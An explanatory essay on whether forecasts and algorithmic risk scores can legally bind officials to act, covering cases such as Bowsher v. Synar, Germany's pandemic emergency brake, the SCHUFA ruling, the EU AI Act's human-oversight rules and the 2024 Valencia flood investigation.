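| Who must act | The President, then Congress | The bank's federal supervisors | The commission, then police and local agencies |
| Required act | Any bill that responds to the warning | Listed restrictions on the bank | Listed restrictions on traffic, building and generators |
| Who enforces it | Nobody outside the two branches that must act | Inspectors general and GAO, mostly after a loss | The Supreme Court, sometimes within days |
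| When the trigger is met | Up to six years ahead | Often when the bank is past saving | From days late to about a day early |
| Record | One proposal for 15 warnings | Heavy use of the steps, but little early action | Orders issued, sometimes late; patchy enforcement |

Naming the responsible official evidently isn't enough to ensure action. The duty that falls on the President personally is as clearly assigned as a duty can be, but it has the worst record of the three. The Delhi plan spreads its duties over several states and dozens of agencies, and its orders still go out, although the agencies don't always follow them.

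It helps when a law orders specific acts, because outsiders can check whether officials carried them out. A lawyer standing at a Delhi checkpoint can see whether police turn a truck back, and an examiner can see whether a bank has paid a dividend. Nobody can be as sure whether a budget proposal "responds" to a Medicare warning, so Obama could call the duty non-binding and claim to have dealt with the problem in the same document.

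Outside enforcement seems to matter most when it comes quickly. When a bank failure costs the fund a large sum, American law requires the inspector general to review what went wrong. Those reviews can improve the next examination, but they can't recover the money. The Indian judges stepped in while the smog was still over the city, so their order could affect the harm. But they also took over decisions for which they had less expertise than the commission, and building workers bore part of the burden of their caution.

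Officials need an early indicator for their action to work, but the indicator does little to make them act. Medicare's trigger gave presidents years of notice, which they did not use. Bank supervisors had to act when capital fell, but that duty took effect too late to prevent the losses. The United States lacks an early indicator with a specific duty attached. Congress tried to create one in 2010, but the Federal Reserve never completed it.

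Three cases can't show how much each of these features contributes, because the required acts also differ in how politically risky they are for the official. Supervisors restrict somebody else's bank and the Delhi commission doesn't face voters, but a president who proposes Medicare cuts could lose votes at the next election. Even if a court could have enforced the Medicare duty, presidents might have proposed only token bills.

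Medicare has a rule that avoids this problem. Each year, premiums and the government's contribution for doctors' services and drugs adjust automatically to cover the expected cost, without the president having to propose an increase. This keeps those parts of the programme solvent, but it also sends more general revenue to Medicare whenever costs rise, which helps to trigger the warning that presidents ignore.

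## May a model's output lawfully bind an official?

Congress could order bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital ratio fell below a set level because it had given them their powers. A mayor or agency head usually can't create a binding trigger alone, however good the model is.

### Discretion that officials may not give away

In England and other common-law countries, an official with statutory discretion has to use it. The official may adopt a policy but must stay willing to depart from it. Lawyers call applying a policy without exceptions "fettering" the discretion, and a court can set aside the resulting decision.

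The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government could pay grants towards new equipment, but had a policy of refusing them for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because a ministry may have a firm policy, even one that amounts to a rule, if it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

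An official also may not let someone else make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, another English case from 1970, the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel from good farmland. His policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

Suppose a statute says the mayor of the river town "may" order an evacuation, and the mayor announces that the town will evacuate whenever the forecast reaches 60 percent. A market trader could argue that the mayor had handed the decision to the forecaster. The town could probably defend a presumption in favour of evacuating at that level, as long as the mayor would consider evidence of a broken gauge.

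The bar on fettering protects a legislature's choice to give an official discretion, so the legislature can go further and remove that discretion by changing "may" to "must" in the statute. Implementing rules normally can't make that change unless the statute allows it. In the Philippines, the President "may" declare a state of imminent disaster, so a rule ordering a declaration at a set wind speed would be open to challenge. A rule that sets the steps for spending is safer because Congress asked for one.

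American agencies can bind themselves more freely if Congress has given them the power to make regulations. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the health department use a published grid to decide whether suitable jobs existed for people claiming disability benefits. The grid combined age, education, work experience and physical ability. Claimants could still offer evidence that the grid didn't fit them.

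Even a statutory duty doesn't eliminate discretion. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI moves discretion between levels of government instead of simply reducing or increasing it. If the mayor must evacuate at 60 percent, the committee that picked the figure and the engineers who update the model make the real choice. A statute should therefore name the body that sets the trigger and require it to publish its reasons. Otherwise, people with no clear legal authority may make the decision.

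### Who may operate the trigger

The constitution may also restrict whom a legislature can put in charge of a trigger. The main American case is the Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned automatic budget cuts.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in 1991. If the expected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a specified margin, the government had to cut spending to reach the target. Half of the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, though some programmes were exempt.

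A forecast triggered the cuts. The President's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the coming deficit and calculated the cuts required in every programme. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the agency that later criticised the bank regulators. The Comptroller General reviewed the figures and reported to the President, who had to order exactly those cuts. Congress then had a period in which to reduce spending by other means, and if it did not, the order took effect.

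Congressman Mike Synar, who had voted against the Act, sued within hours of its signing. A union of federal employees also sued, because the Act had suspended cost-of-living increases for its members. The Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. It held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, and Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes as broad as "inefficiency". Justice White argued in dissent that Congress was unlikely to use this power. The majority answered that the separation of powers cannot depend on whether an officer is on good terms with Congress.

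The Act's defenders argued that the Comptroller General's task was "essentially ministerial and mechanical". The Court disagreed, because the Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the Act to decide which calculations it required. A government that called its flood trigger a mere calculation would face a similar objection, because somebody has to decide which run of the model counts and whether a missing gauge reading invalidates that run.

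The Court objected to who triggered the cuts, not to automatic cuts as such. The lower court had considered whether Congress had delegated too much of its power, and found the Act's standards specific enough. The objection to the Medicare duty was different because it concerned a president's freedom to choose which laws to propose.

Congress had expected a challenge and included a fallback. If the courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, the joint report would go to a special committee of Congress, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. Both chambers then had to pass the resolution and the President had to sign it. The Act could still operate this way, but politicians could now stop the cuts by doing nothing. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic trigger by giving the final calculation to the President's budget office.

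That solved the constitutional problem but removed a check the House had wanted. The House had wanted the Comptroller General involved because it suspected the budget office of favouring the President. A drafter in the United States can give the trigger to an executive agency and require it to explain any difference from an independent forecast, but cannot let an officer under Congress's control make the final decision.

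### Germany's emergency brake

A valid statute with a suitable operator can still violate the rights of the people it restricts. Germany's emergency brake became a test case in 2021 because parliament did not let any official decide whether the restrictions should begin.

That March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the heads of the state governments agreed to tighten pandemic restrictions wherever a district had more than 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Each state had to write this into its own rules, and the results were uneven. North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, let districts above the threshold keep shops open to customers with a negative test. The federal parliament concluded that such differences were leaving gaps in protection and passed a law that applied the threshold directly. The law took effect on 23 April.

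The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) explains that the restrictions applied from the second day after a district had exceeded 100 new infections per 100,000 people in a week on three consecutive days. A district that was over the threshold on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would have a curfew on Friday. The restrictions ended on the second day after the district had stayed below the threshold for five consecutive working days.

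Under the brake, members of a household could meet only one other person, plus that person's children under 14. Everyone had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except for work, emergencies and, until midnight, solitary exercise. People who broke either rule risked a fine. The law also restricted shops, restaurants, sport and culture. DW's *Federal COVID measures were legal* (2021) reports that it closed schools too. The law was due to expire on 30 June.

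Critics objected that no official had made a decision that people could challenge in court. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to suspend the curfew in *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021), published on 5 May, but left open whether the curfew was constitutional. The court upheld both the curfew and the contact restrictions in an order dated 19 November.

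**Judicial review.** The German constitution guarantees a court remedy against acts of public authority. The judges held that this guarantee covers acts of the executive but not those of parliament, whose laws the Constitutional Court reviews. People could still ask an ordinary court to declare that the restrictions did not apply to them or that they qualified for an exemption. The judges accepted that legislation generally leaves less room for individual circumstances than an official's decision. But the realistic alternative in an epidemic was a government ordinance for the whole population, which would not have been tailored to individual cases either.

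Parliament had not taken over the executive's job, because officials still interpreted the rules, checked compliance and imposed fines. The states' uneven record gave parliament enough reason to act directly. The trigger was also clear enough to support a fine, because the national public health institute published the infection rates and local authorities had to announce the dates on which restrictions would start and end.

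**Proportionality.** German law allows a restriction of basic rights only if it has a legitimate purpose, can help achieve it, goes no further than necessary and does not impose an excessive burden. Protecting lives and keeping hospitals working was clearly a legitimate purpose. About 5,000 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care when parliament passed the law.

Parliament had chosen the infection rate because it gave the earliest warning of pressure on hospitals. The judges found this reasonable and left the exact figure of 100 to parliament. They also held that a law does not become unsuitable because the prediction behind it turns out to be wrong, provided the prediction was tenable at the time. But the legislature's leeway may shrink the longer a measure lasts, if it could have obtained better evidence and didn't. A government that never retested its flood trigger might therefore lose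 a later court challenge, even if it would have won the same challenge in the first year.

On necessity, the judges found no milder measure that would clearly have worked as well. Only 6.9 percent of the population had received two vaccine doses. Applying the trigger to areas smaller than districts would have restricted fewer people, but the judges thought it would have been less effective.

The Federal Constitutional Court treated the burden as serious, especially for single people living alone, and said that governments may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger. Its *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021) explains that the court upheld the law partly because the restrictions applied only where the infection rate was high, ended when it fell and could last about two months at most. The government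 also exempted vaccinated and recovered people from some of them on 8 May.

The ruling strongly supports a self-executing rule, but only one with similar limits. The trigger was a count of reported infections that anyone could look up. If the trigger were a secret model's forecast, people would find it much harder to know when a restriction would begin or to show that it had begun by mistake. The final ruling also came almost five months after the law expired, so a victory would have been of little use to people who had already had to stay indoors in the evenings.

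The expiry date also had a drawback. According to Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final decisions on the federal emergency brake*, some regions had more than 1,000 infections per 100,000 people in a week when the court published its decision. That was ten times the old trigger, but the brake no longer existed and politicians were hesitating over another lockdown. Many more people had been vaccinated by then, so the old threshold would have been a poorer guide to the danger. Still, the choice of whether to impose a lockdown had returned to the politicians whose uneven response had led to the law.

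### Warnings about places and scores about people

The German judges contrasted the brake with a "single-person law", which restricts the rights of particular people. Parliament may pass one only if there is a compelling need, because officials and courts normally deal with individual cases. A law that closed one named campsite would be much harder to defend than a general law that closed all riverside land at a flood trigger.

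Data protection law also treats warnings about people differently from warnings about places, because a score for the chance that a named man will attack his wife concerns a particular person, while a forecast that the river will reach 16 metres does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

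The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it much harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

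The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because a poor one led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The court took its account of the banks' behaviour from the German court that referred the case (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It could therefore reach a different result for a score that officials often set aside.

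A mandatory response protocol makes Article 22 more likely to apply, because a score that officials must follow is decisive by law. If it applies, the legislature has to authorise the scoring and provide safeguards. According to the ruling, these include sound statistical methods, steps to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and a right for the person to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Someone who cannot change the result could hardly provide that intervention. A law could probably require officials to follow a score unless the person successfully challenges it, but an absolute duty looks hard to reconcile with the ruling.

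Police work generally falls under a separate EU directive, which has a similar ban on automated decisions that harm people. A challenge to VioGén would start with that directive. *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025) describes VioGén as semi-automated.

### The Austrian job-seekers' score

Austria's public employment service has spent years in court over whether its advisers, rather than a model, really make the decisions. The service developed the model to estimate a job-seeker's prospects from facts such as age, gender, education, health and work history. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, explain that it sorts people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The service wanted to concentrate on the middle group, where it expected help to make the most difference.

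Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, records in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) that advisers at the employment service were to be required to use the model from January 2021. The data protection authority banned the model in August 2020, and a lower court lifted the ban that December. Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco report that it held that telling advisers not to accept the result unquestioningly did not in itself show that they made the decision. The statute governing the employment service also did not authorise automated decisions.

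The lower court approved the system again on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the judges found advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the model using other information. On this reasoning, agencies can use scores without a special statute, but only if the scores do not bind officials. If Austrian advisers came to accept nearly every score despite this authority, as German banks did, the SCHUFA reasoning would again apply.

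The table gives a likely reading of Article 22 for four protocols that an EU town might adopt.

| Model output | Required response | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the river floods | Evacuate the low streets | No, because the forecast isn't about a person |
| Share of a village that will flood | Pay every enrolled family the same amount | Probably not, if no score decides who gets paid |
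| Need score for each family | Pay the families with the highest scores | Probably, because the score decides who gets money |
| Chance that each patient will need rescuing | Send ambulances in order of score | Probably, if dispatchers almost always follow the order |

A protocol can therefore require officials to act for a whole area but leave decisions about individual people to staff. For example, a town could make the evacuation mandatory but let staff change the order in which they send ambulances when someone calls with better information.

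### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the designers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in policing, employment, credit and critical infrastructure, to make human oversight possible. Under the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output. They must also be able to interpret it correctly, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

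These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act distinguishes between places and people less clearly than Article 22 does. A model that only forecasts a river's height probably isn't high-risk, but one that controls road traffic as a safety device or determines where rescuers go could be.

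It is also unclear how far Article 14 limits a binding trigger. The article mainly covers what a system must allow an overseer to do, and it doesn't expressly stop a legislature from telling officials when to follow a warning. But a one-way override fits the article awkwardly, because it bars the official from reversing a high score. A cautious drafter would let a named senior official lower a score, but only on recorded evidence of faulty data.

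### Whether required oversight corrects the model

Critics doubt that rules like Article 14 will achieve much. An expert quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is checking. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works.

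In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies require. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a flawed model look acceptable and lets its makers and the agency shift the blame to the front-line official.

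There is some evidence that human oversight can catch errors in a model's output. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of the scores that a software fault had made too low. Letting officials override the model also gives the person affected someone to talk to, which matters even if it rarely changes the result. The AI Act combines human oversight with requirements for the data, accuracy and testing of high-risk systems.

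Weak oversight is also a poor reason to make the model binding. If officials already accept nearly every warning, removing their power to override would change few decisions, but it would take away the chance to catch a broken gauge. Weak oversight is a stronger objection to agencies using an official's signature to avoid the safeguards for automated decisions.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that people can oversee a model before relying on them to do so. This is practical for a flood or police protocol. The agency could include cases with known faults in officials' training and count how many the officials catch. If they miss most of the faulty cases, the legislature should assume that the model's output determines the decision, and provide for better data checks and a quick way to appeal.

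## What the courts do when a warning is ignored

If the mayor of the river town ignores a flood forecast, a court could in theory order an evacuation while there is still time. More often, judges see the case years later and must decide whether anyone is responsible for the deaths. Either way, the people suing or prosecuting have to show that the official had a legal duty to act.

### Ordering an official to act

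American law lets people ask a federal court to order an agency to do something that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits these orders to specific acts. A conservation group complained that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, was letting off-road vehicles damage parts of Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau to avoid impairing these areas.

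The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The duty to avoid impairing the land was mandatory, but the bureau could choose how to meet it. The bureau had also said in its land use plan that it would monitor the vehicles, but the Court held that this was not a binding commitment.

A law requiring the river town to "protect residents from floods" would fail this test, but a law requiring the mayor to order the low streets evacuated within 12 hours of a forecast giving a 60 percent chance of flooding should pass. If a law sets a deadline but leaves the content open, a court can order the agency to decide but can't tell it what to decide. The Federal Reserve missed such a deadline for its rules on an earlier bank trigger. No one could have used *Norton* to enforce the Medicare duty, because that duty fell on the President,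 and the Supreme Court had held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the law that allows these claims.

Even a well-drafted duty is hard to enforce within three days, because a resident would have to find a lawyer and get a court order in time for the evacuation buses to run. India's Supreme Court could intervene in Delhi because the smog lasted for weeks and the case was already before it. For floods, courts are more useful in the dry season, when they can order an agency to write the evacuation plan the law requires.

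### A law that said "shall arrest"

Even when a duty is fairly specific, the person it protects can be unable to enforce it. In June 1999, Jessica Gonzales's estranged husband took their three daughters from outside her home in Castle Rock, Colorado, despite a restraining order. She contacted the police repeatedly that evening, and they kept telling her to wait. Early the next morning, the husband opened fire at the police station. Officers shot back and killed him, then found the girls' bodies in his truck, according to *Castle Rock v. Gonzales*, a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case that followed.

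Colorado law said that officers "shall arrest" someone who breaks a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. Gonzales argued that the town had deprived her of this protection without due process. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 7–2. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that police have long kept some discretion under laws that appear to require arrests. He gave the example of a suspect who has left the scene and can't be found (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2005). He added that even a truly mandatory law would not necessarily give Gonzales a personal right to have the police enforce it.

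According to The New York Times, the two dissenters replied that Colorado and other states had removed police discretion on purpose, because officers were not enforcing the law against domestic violence. They seem to be right about the states' purpose, but drafters should still plan for the majority's view. A flood law that says the mayor "must" evacuate should also state that the mayor has no discretion, identify whom the duty protects, and specify that those people can sue.

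### Precise rules and immunity from damages

Precise wording also affects whether victims can claim compensation. The US government lets people sue it for its employees' negligence, but not for how those employees use their discretion, even if they abuse it.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. His family said that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the test data its rules required, and that another had wrongly approved the release of the batch. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, holding that the immunity doesn't apply when a statute, regulation or policy specifically prescribes what an employee must do, because the employee then has no choice. Where there is a choice, the immunity covers only judgments based on public policy, such as how to divide a limited budget.

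Vague duties give the government a lot of protection from liability, as *Brown v. United States* (1986) shows. In November 1980, a storm that the National Weather Service had not forecast caught lobster boats off the coast of New England. A wind sensor on the nearest weather buoy had been broken for months. A trial judge awarded $1.25 million to the families of three drowned fishermen, but an appeals court overturned the award because the government had discretion over how it ran its forecasting service. If a regulation had required staff to repair failed sensors within 30 days, *Berkovitz* suggests that the government would not have been immune for missing that deadline.

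An agency that writes its own protocol has a reason to keep it vague, because each precise instruction reduces the agency's immunity. This is a good argument for putting the trigger and deadline in a statute or in regulations the statute requires.

### Real and immediate risks

European human rights law depends less on the wording of a statute. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, requires governments to take reasonable steps to protect life.

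The European Court of Human Rights set out the main test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The court held that a government breaches the Convention if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and didn't take reasonable measures within their powers that might have been expected to avoid it. The family lost on this point because the judges did not think the police should have realised that the teacher was about to kill.

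In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the court applied similar reasoning to a natural disaster. A state research institute had repeatedly told officials in the mountain town of Tyrnauz that its mudslide dam was damaged. It asked them to repair the dam, or at least to set up observation posts so people would have time to escape. The officials did neither, and in July 2000 mudslides killed at least eight people. The court found that Russia had violated the right to life. Governments have wide discretion over how to spend limited funds, but Russia had taken no measures before the disaster. The court rejected the residents' claim for damaged property because it was unclear whether a repaired dam would have saved their homes from such a powerful slide.

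In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a woman reported her husband's violence, and the police barred him from their home. Three days later he shot their eight-year-old son at school. The court held that police must assess the risk in such cases proactively and comprehensively, without relying only on the victim's view. It recommended standardised checklists. The Austrian police had not used one, but the judges decided by ten votes to seven that the police assessment was adequate and that officers could not have foreseen a lethal attack on the children.

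That reasoning puts some pressure on police who accept a low VioGén score without looking further, particularly when the woman is too frightened to answer fully. But these judgments came eight to eleven years after the deaths, so while they can change how police handle later cases, they can't make anyone act on a warning when it is issued.

### The duty to prevent genocide

Governments can also have a duty to act on warnings about other countries. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, though it had not committed genocide itself. Bosnian Serb forces had massacred more than 7,000 men and boys there in 1995. The duty begins when a government learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The government must then use all means reasonably available to it. The court expects more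 from a government with more influence over the perpetrators, and Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb army.

The court nevertheless awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have prevented the massacre if it had tried.

On this test, governments that received the Yale lab's reports on El Fasher could hardly claim ignorance of the danger. They could still argue that they could not have been expected to foresee genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group, or that they could not have restrained the RSF. Britain had much less influence over the RSF than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb army. The court also needs jurisdiction. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of supporting genocide by the RSF, which the Emirates denies. The court dismissed the case in May 2025 because the Emirates had not accepted its authority over such disputes.

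### Whether a model's alert counts as knowledge

No court seems to have ruled yet that a machine-learned score alone gives an official legal knowledge of a danger. Existing cases suggest that it often could, and that the harm doesn't have to be likely.

In *Rabone v Pennine Care* (2012), the UK Supreme Court applied the *Osman* test to a hospital that had let a suicidal patient go home. An expert put the risk of suicide at about 5 percent on the day she left, rising to 20 percent two days later. The court held that this risk was real and immediate. In the earlier example of a town that floods in 10 of 1,000 weeks, about 15 percent of the alarms were true. If a flood there would probably kill someone, the mayor could still know of a real risk from an alarm that is probably false.

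The test is harder to apply to scores for rare crimes. On the Spanish ministry's figures, even a woman at ten times the average risk in VioGén would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of being killed, which a court might not accept as a real and immediate risk without other evidence. But the Convention also requires governments to protect people from serious ill-treatment, and repeat attacks are much more common than killings.

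The alert also has to reach the authorities or be something they should have checked. A judge could reasonably expect an emergency office to read alerts from its own flood system, but not the output of a research model it had never heard of.

Officials can still have good reasons to doubt an alert. A mayor who records at the time that the upstream gauge has failed will be more convincing than one who first mentions it in court. A mandatory response protocol simplifies the dispute because the court doesn't have to establish what the mayor believed. If the law requires evacuation at a 60 percent chance of flooding, the court has to establish only what the forecast was and whether an exception applied.

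### The Valencia flood

On 29 October 2024, a year's worth of rain fell in parts of eastern Spain within hours, according to Terra Daily. Spaniards call this kind of storm a *dana*. Water poured down normally dry ravines into the towns around the city of Valencia, including some where it was not raining and people had no reason to expect a flood.

The times below come mainly from Ara Balears' *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025) and Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*.

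| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The state weather agency, Aemet, issues a red warning for two of the province's four zones |
| 12:23 p.m. | The national government's delegate offers military rescuers; the region accepts at 2:53 p.m. |
| 2:30 p.m. | Firefighters who were watching the main ravines withdraw |
| 5:00 p.m. | The region's emergency committee meets |
| About 5:10 p.m. | A senior emergency official suggests telling people to stay indoors |
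| 6:00 p.m. | The Poyo ravine, where most of the victims die, is overflowing |
| 6:43 p.m. | The river authority emails a warning about the ravine |
| 8:11 p.m. | The first phone alert tells people to avoid travelling |
| 8:57 p.m. | A second alert tells people to stay at home and go to higher floors |

The first phone alert came more than 12 hours after the red warning and three hours after the official's suggestion. During that time the committee worried mainly that a dam on another river, the Magro, would fail. Between 5 and 6 p.m. the emergency line received 2,438 calls, but fewer than half the planned staff were on duty. Ara Balears reports that technicians knew the Poyo ravine was overflowing but did not tell the senior officials, partly because they were not authorised to interrupt the meeting. The committee seems to have learned of the overflow only after 7 p.m., when mayors began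 to call.

Its members also argued about the wording. At 7:54 p.m., José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to regional president Carlos Mazón, messaged the regional interior minister to ask her not to confine anyone. At 8:08 he told her that confinement would need a state of alarm, which only the national government can declare. A transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, quotes these messages. According to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*, the investigating judge found that legal consultations and drafting a version in Valencian, the regional language, also caused delay. A technician needed only 2 minutes and 35 seconds to validate the message.

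The judge has since raised the number of deaths in the case to 232 (Ara, *The judge of the dana raises to 232 the number of deaths*, 2026).

### Who had a duty to warn

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, is investigating two former officials for alleged negligent homicide and injury: Salomé Pradas, who was the regional minister for justice and the interior, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy for emergencies. The case has not reached trial.

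Under Spanish law, failing to prevent a death can amount to homicide only if the person had a specific legal duty to prevent it, known as the "position of guarantor". In an order of 10 September 2026, described in Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *La jutgessa rebutja els recursos de Pradas i Argüeso* (2026), Ruiz Tobarra wrote that Pradas and Argüeso had held this position since the region's flood plan was activated, because they directed the plan and it made them responsible for watching the ravines.

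Pradas argues that the river authority did not give the region enough information to warn the public. The judge replies that Aemet's warnings came early enough, and that the region could have contacted the towns, used its own staff to watch the ravines and analysed the emergency calls. When the judge opened the investigation into Pradas in March 2025, she said that the problem "doesn't lie in the absence of information", Reuters reported. She accepted that officials might have failed to understand the warnings rather than ignored them. If so, this was not a case of politicians overriding a warning, and officials needed clearer forecasts of where the water would go at least as much as a duty to act.

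Mazón, who resigned in 2025, is not under investigation. In a request seen by Ara, Ruiz Tobarra asked the regional High Court to investigate him too, arguing that Pradas and Argüeso could not be solely responsible and that the law made him responsible for coordinating the regional government. The court refused unanimously in March 2026. According to Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón*, the judges held that regional law put Pradas in sole command of the emergency. Mazón's government would have taken over only if he had declared a catastrophic emergency, which he never did. In the ruling, quoted by El Cronista, the judges called the suggestion that he had helped to delay the alert "mere conjecture". The court later rejected appeals against its decision.

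The High Court may well have read the law correctly, but the result exposes a weakness in it. If leaders acquire a duty only by declaring an emergency, they can avoid the added legal risk by not declaring one. The Philippine disaster law has a similar gap, because it lets the President decide whether to declare a state of imminent disaster. A trigger that transferred the duty automatically, such as a red warning for most of a province, would close the gap.

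### Whether an earlier alert would have saved lives

Ruiz Tobarra has maintained since early 2025 that the officials could have prevented deaths, though not the damage to property. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reports her view that the first alert was very late and also wrong, because it advised people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, and many victims died at home, in garages or in the street. In October 2026 she wrote that people would have survived if Pradas and Argüeso had done their jobs, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026).

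In a brief described by Ara's *Mazón dismisses that there was a relationship* (2026), Mazón's lawyer argues that there is no causal link between the deaths and anything the suspects did or failed to do. In her answer three days later, the judge again criticised the late alert and asked why officials had not used other ways to warn people earlier, according to Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *La jutgessa sosté que la “tesi exculpatòria” de Mazón inculpa Pradas* (2026).

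Whether an earlier alert would have prevented a death probably differs from victim to victim. A message at 5:20 p.m. telling people to move upstairs would plausibly have saved someone who went down to a garage at 7 p.m. to rescue a car. It is less clear that it would have saved someone who couldn't climb stairs. The latest victim added to the official count, a woman who depended on oxygen equipment, fell ill when the flood cut off her electricity and died eight days after the flood. The judge found that the power cut led to her death, but that doesn't establish that an earlier phone alert would have prevented it.

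A criminal court would need stronger proof of causation than the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether reasonable measures might have been expected to avoid the risk. Victims' families could therefore win a human rights claim against Spain even if no one is convicted.

In September 2026 the judge extended the inquiry by six months because of the "great complexity" and "extreme gravity" of the case, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana prorroga seis meses más la instrucción* (2026). It will run until at least April 2027. *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that the judge is still waiting for witnesses, forensic reports and information about Cuenca's communications. More than 500 witnesses had testified by March. The suspects also object to the judge, Ruiz Tobarra. *Salomé Pradas recurre el archivo de sus quejas contra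 la jueza* (Marco, 2026) reports that in November Pradas was appealing the dismissal of her complaints about the judge, and À Punt (2026) reports that Argüeso planned a similar appeal.

An article for the Planetary Security Initiative (2025) uses Valencia to argue that laws should make alerts automatically trigger evacuations and other funded responses, without ad hoc political decisions. Valencia already had a flood plan, which the judge read as putting named officials in charge. But officials apparently had no message ready to send and had not agreed whether they could tell people to stay indoors. A protocol that settled both in advance, and required the committee to meet as soon as Aemet issued a red warning, could have saved hours even if everyone was acting in good faith.

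### How liability changes what officials do

The main argument for liability is deterrence. If an official risks blame for a false alarm but nothing for a missed event, a legal penalty can correct the imbalance. Let A be the personal cost to the mayor of a false alarm and B the personal cost of a flood without an evacuation. A mayor who thinks only of these costs will evacuate when:

p × B > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + B)

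If A is 3 and B is 2, the mayor waits for a 60 percent chance of a flood before ordering an evacuation. If the threat of prosecution raises B to 12, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If it raises B to 57, the threshold falls to 5 percent. If 20 percent is the best threshold for the town, the moderate penalty improves the mayor's decisions, but the severe one leads to many needless evacuations.

Legislators can't set the penalty this precisely, and prosecutions are so rare that officials can only guess at their risk of being prosecuted. There is little direct evidence that the threat of prosecution makes officials warn people earlier. On the day of the flood, the alert was late even though negligent homicide was already a crime in Spain.

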